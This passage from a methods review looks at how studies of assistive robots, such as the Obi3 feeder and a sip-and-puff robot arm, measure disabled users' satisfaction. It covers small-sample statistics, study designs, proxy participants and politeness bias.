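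The less favourable answers are more informative. On five-point scales, the older users rated most aspects of the device above 4, but their comfort with fitting it into daily routines averaged 3.44, and their answers about social settings averaged between 2.50 and 3.78. In interviews, one user compared taking the Obi3 to a restaurant with putting a briefcase on the table, and others complained that the spoon often came up empty. People could like the device at home and give it a usability score in the 80s, yet still not want to take it out. The interviews also include a 35-year-old with a spinal cord injury, but the paper's tables of users list nobody of that age or with that diagnosis.

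DESĪN, the company that makes the Obi3, paid for the study, coordinated it, and contributed to its design and interpretation. Its staff screened the candidates. Three of the four authors have financial ties to the company, including Fairman, who is now its director of clinical affairs, and a part-owner. One purpose of the study was to support insurance coverage. The authors disclose all this and took some precautions. A researcher from outside the company did the interviews, and the part-owner took no part in the data analysis. The funding is a good reason to want an independent trial with a comparison device, though it doesn't make the scores false.

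### Two people with spinal cord injuries

In *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall tested personalised help for sip-and-puff users at Northwestern University. Their software builds on the earlier simulated study of breaths that the sensor misreads. It predicts where each command would move a real arm, and if the robot's hand would hit a known object, it treats the command as a mistake. It then uses the same two personal tests as that study to infer what the person meant. If it is confident enough, it corrects the command; otherwise, it blocks it.

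A woman of 40 and a man of 58, both with injuries to the cervical spine, used the arm to take a cup from a shelf and put it down in a tight space. Each made two attempts with the assistance and two without:

| Measure | Woman, no help | Woman, with help | Man, no help | Man, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Collisions | 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
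| Mode changes | 34 and 49 | 33 and 61 | 135 and 126 | 171 and 206 |
| Time (seconds) | 119 and 167 | 124 and 149 | 455 and 528 | 350 and 351 |
| NASA-TLX | 52.3 | 49.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |

The assistance prevented every collision, which is expected because the software blocks commands that lead to collisions. A simpler filter without the personal models might have done the same, but the study didn't test one. The researchers also conclude that their system reduces mental workload, but the scores fell by only 2.8 points for the woman and 0.2 for the man.

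The man's scores are a reason to be cautious about NASA-TLX. He hit things 11 times in two unassisted attempts and failed one of them, yet reported a workload of about 9 out of 100. The researchers attributed this to his confidence, and he also enjoys video games. The woman did far better but reported a workload almost six times as high. Both found the robot obstructive, a complaint the numbers in the table don't show, because its cautious safety checks stopped movements for reasons they didn't understand.

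### What ten people can show

Suppose that ten people try two systems and eight prefer the new one. If neither system were really more popular, each person's choice would be like the toss of a coin. A *sign test* gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction:

$$p=2\times\frac{\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}}=\frac{112}{1024}\approx 0.11.$$

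Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05. A 9–1 split meets that threshold (*p* = 0.02) but an 8–2 split does not, so one person can change whether the result for the new system is significant.

A result that isn't significant does not show that people have no preference. For the 8–2 split, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all users who prefer the new system runs from 44% to 97%. If 70% of all users really preferred it, only about 15% of ten-person studies would produce a split of 9–1 or better in its favour. The same proportion among 20 people, 16 to 4, gives *p* = 0.01, while even a unanimous choice among five people gives *p* = 0.06.

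Small studies also tend to measure many outcomes. If a researcher tests the six NASA-TLX scales separately at the usual 5% threshold and they vary independently, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 26% even when the systems are equally demanding. Deciding beforehand which measure matters most helps avoid such false positives.

### Comparing people with themselves

Disabled users differ so much that most researchers use a *within-person design*, in which every participant tries every system. In the Northwestern study, for example, the assistance cut the woman's average time by about 5% and the man's by 29%. If she had tried only the assisted version and he only the unassisted one, the assistance would have seemed to cut the time by 72%. If they had swapped versions, the assistance would have seemed to more than double the time.

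Testing the same person twice has a drawback, because the first attempt affects the second. Ranganeni, Ponto and Cakmak (2023), in *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots*, had people drive a mobile manipulator around a real kitchen through a web browser, once with the default settings and once with settings they had chosen. When people had to move the arm and gripper, most were faster the second time, whichever settings they used. If everyone had used their own settings second, the researchers might have credited the settings with an improvement that came from practice.

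They avoided this by varying the order, which is called *counterbalancing*. If practice makes everyone 20 seconds faster on the second system and half the participants start with each system, both systems benefit equally. Counterbalancing works less well when one method affects the other much more than the reverse, as when the long series of pairwise choices in Shankar's study exhausted one participant before the next method.

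A *single-case design* applies the same idea to one person over many sessions. Suppose a robot feeds someone at ten dinners, approaching quickly at five and slowly at five, in random order, and the person rates each meal. There are 252 ways to choose which five dinners get the quick approach. If those five get the highest ratings, the two-sided *p* is 2/252, or 0.008. This is strong evidence about one person, which is what someone setting up that person's robot needs.

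Nanavati and colleagues recommend such methods for home trials. These methods require enough repetitions and conditions that can be switched back and forth. The Northwestern man was faster in both assisted attempts than in either unassisted one, but two assisted and two unassisted attempts can be ordered in only six ways. If the order had been random and the assistance had made no difference, there would still have been a one in six chance of this result.

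### People who stand in for users

Statistical tests can't correct for recruiting participants who don't represent the intended users. Half of the 87 papers in the review had no disabled participants, and the proportion was higher among studies that evaluated a finished system. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) gives some of the reasons. Researchers often recruit students, and disabled people face barriers to entering college. To visit a laboratory, disabled participants may also have to book a caregiver and an accessible vehicle and rearrange meals and medication, and payment for the session doesn't cover these arrangements.

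Researchers often compromise by testing a system on non-disabled people and then on one disabled person. For example, *SARI* (2022) describes two studies in which non-disabled people used a handheld joystick, followed by a pilot in which a disabled adult who regularly operates robot arms used a web page. Because both the person and the interface changed, the pilot can show that the system is usable, but not whether the earlier results carry over.

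Other researchers simulate an impairment in able-bodied volunteers with a blindfold, a brace or, as in the sandwich study, resistance bands. This is a reasonable way to check whether software responds to a restricted movement, but it measures satisfaction poorly because the volunteers don't experience the pain and fatigue that may come with a real impairment or have the skills that people develop over years of living with one.

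Researchers can also test a robot before its software exists by running a *Wizard of Oz* study, in which a hidden person does the software's work. Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* for an arm that fetches whatever the user looks at. They surveyed 34 people online, including people with severe motor disabilities, relatives and medical professionals, and had 24 non-disabled people use the arm in person. More than half of those surveyed thought that they, or the person they cared for, could use the arm.

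That is useful to know before building the software, but it is a forecast by people who had only seen a demonstration. In the laboratory, 70% of attempts to select an object by looking at it for half a second succeeded, and small, thin and overlapping objects were especially difficult. A hidden operator can hide such failures, so people may be rating a robot that detects their choices more reliably than the one they would get. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues also heard more worries about safety and the arm's movements from people who had used robots before than from beginners.

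### When researchers test both groups

Few studies directly compare disabled and non-disabled participants, even in the wider field of accessible technology. The survey *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021) found 65 papers that did, or 13.6%.

In Ranganeni's kitchen study, 10 people with motor impairments and 13 without followed the same procedure, which makes it one of the clearest studies for assistive robots. Most people in both groups liked to hold a button down to keep the robot moving. Some non-disabled people instead chose a setting in which each click moves the robot for two seconds, because they were afraid of damaging it. None of the disabled participants chose it, because repeated clicking tired them. One of them could not hold a button down with his head array, so he could not use one of the default settings.

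The disabled group also rated the interface higher in every category. Ranganeni and colleagues suggest this is because the robot could make a real difference to these participants' lives. But the disabled participants also considered themselves better with technology, and they received $100 for the session instead of $50. Still, all ten completed every task, while two of the 13 non-disabled participants failed the last one with their own settings.

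Stalljann, Wöhle and colleagues (2020), in *Performance Analysis of a Head and Eye Motion-Based Control Interface*, found that ten able-bodied people selected buttons about equally fast with head and eye movements. The one participant with tetraplegia, who had limited head movement, was slightly faster with eye movements. In their own study, Nejati Javaremi and Argall also saw differences in how people steered, and they concluded from these that software should learn from the group that will use it.

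These studies are too small to provide a correction factor, and the errors go in both directions. Able-bodied volunteers may overlook fatigue, which makes a system seem easier to use than it is, and undervalue independence, which makes it seem less worthwhile. Tests with these volunteers are most useful for finding software faults and obvious hazards before a disabled person has to come in.

Researchers can also reduce that trouble. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* reports that remote operation made it possible to study a comparatively large group of people with profound motor impairments. The study also used a standard medical test of arm function, so other researchers can compare their robots' results with its own. Goldau's team tested all 24 of its participants in only four days at the trade fair. Remote trials don't work for everything, since participants can't judge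 over a video call how a fork feels in the mouth.

### Novelty and gratitude

A study that lasts an hour or a week may end while users are still excited about a new robot, which can inflate their ratings. It can also miss a benefit because beginners are still struggling with the controls. Nanavati, Pascher and their co-authors learned from long-term partners how people see a robot once the novelty has gone. But such partners tend to be technology enthusiasts, so they may forgive faults that would make someone else stop using the robot.

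Disabled participants may also give overly high ratings out of politeness. Trewin, Marques and Guerreiro (2015), in *Usage of Subjective Scales in Accessibility Research*, found that participants in non-anonymous accessibility studies gave higher average ratings than participants in ordinary usability studies. The difference was largest when participants rated the researchers' own invention. Some of the higher ratings could be deserved, since a device that restores a lost ability is worth more to its user than a small improvement to a website.

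Researchers suspect that participants' praise partly reflects gratitude. In *Accept or Address?*, several reported that participants saw them as trying to help and thanked them instead of criticising. Some participants, after a lifetime of having to prove themselves, emphasised what they could do and played down their difficulties. Others praised any improvement on the frustrating technology they already had. The researchers worried about wasting effort on devices that people praise in a study but would never use.

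A high rating for a single prototype is weak evidence, because users may be polite to the researchers. Politeness is less likely to distort the results when users compare two systems without knowing which one the researchers built, as the wearers in the exoskeleton studies did when they compared gaits. It also helps to use an interviewer from outside the team and to ask about particular occasions. The Obi3 users rated the device highly in general but expressed reservations when asked about taking it to a restaurant.

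### People who cannot speak

A study's average satisfaction score doesn't include the people it left out, who might have given lower ratings. The Obi3 trial excluded anyone who wasn't fluent in English, couldn't give informed consent or had a cognitive impairment that would prevent meaningful participation. Everyone in Shankar's study could speak or type. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), a review of research on how people interact with robots, found 13 studies that deliberately excluded people with certain disabilities or forms of neurodivergence. Many others assumed that participants could see the robot or hear its voice.

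An interview that relies on fluent speech excludes some of the people who need a robot most. The man in the *Independence in the Home* study does not speak, yet he operated a robot in his own house. Others can usually speak but may be unable to on the day of the interview, because vocal strength can vary. Researchers can accept answers by gaze, switch or letter board, send questions in advance and allow several sessions. This takes longer, and some people may be too tired to finish a ten-statement questionnaire, so it helps to choose the two or three questions that matter most.

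Caregivers can add what they have noticed, but their answers can't replace the user's. A caregiver may like a feeder because it frees their hands, while the user misses the conversation at meals. The Obi3 study did better than most by having children under 15 rate their own confidence, enjoyment and safety with the help of emoji, although caregivers sometimes had to interpret the children's views.

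People's behavior with a robot can also show what they think of it. Researchers can offer a person the same choice on several days and see whether the person keeps picking the same option, or record how often the person stops the robot or turns away from it. One Obi3 user immediately dumped food they didn't want and chose something else.
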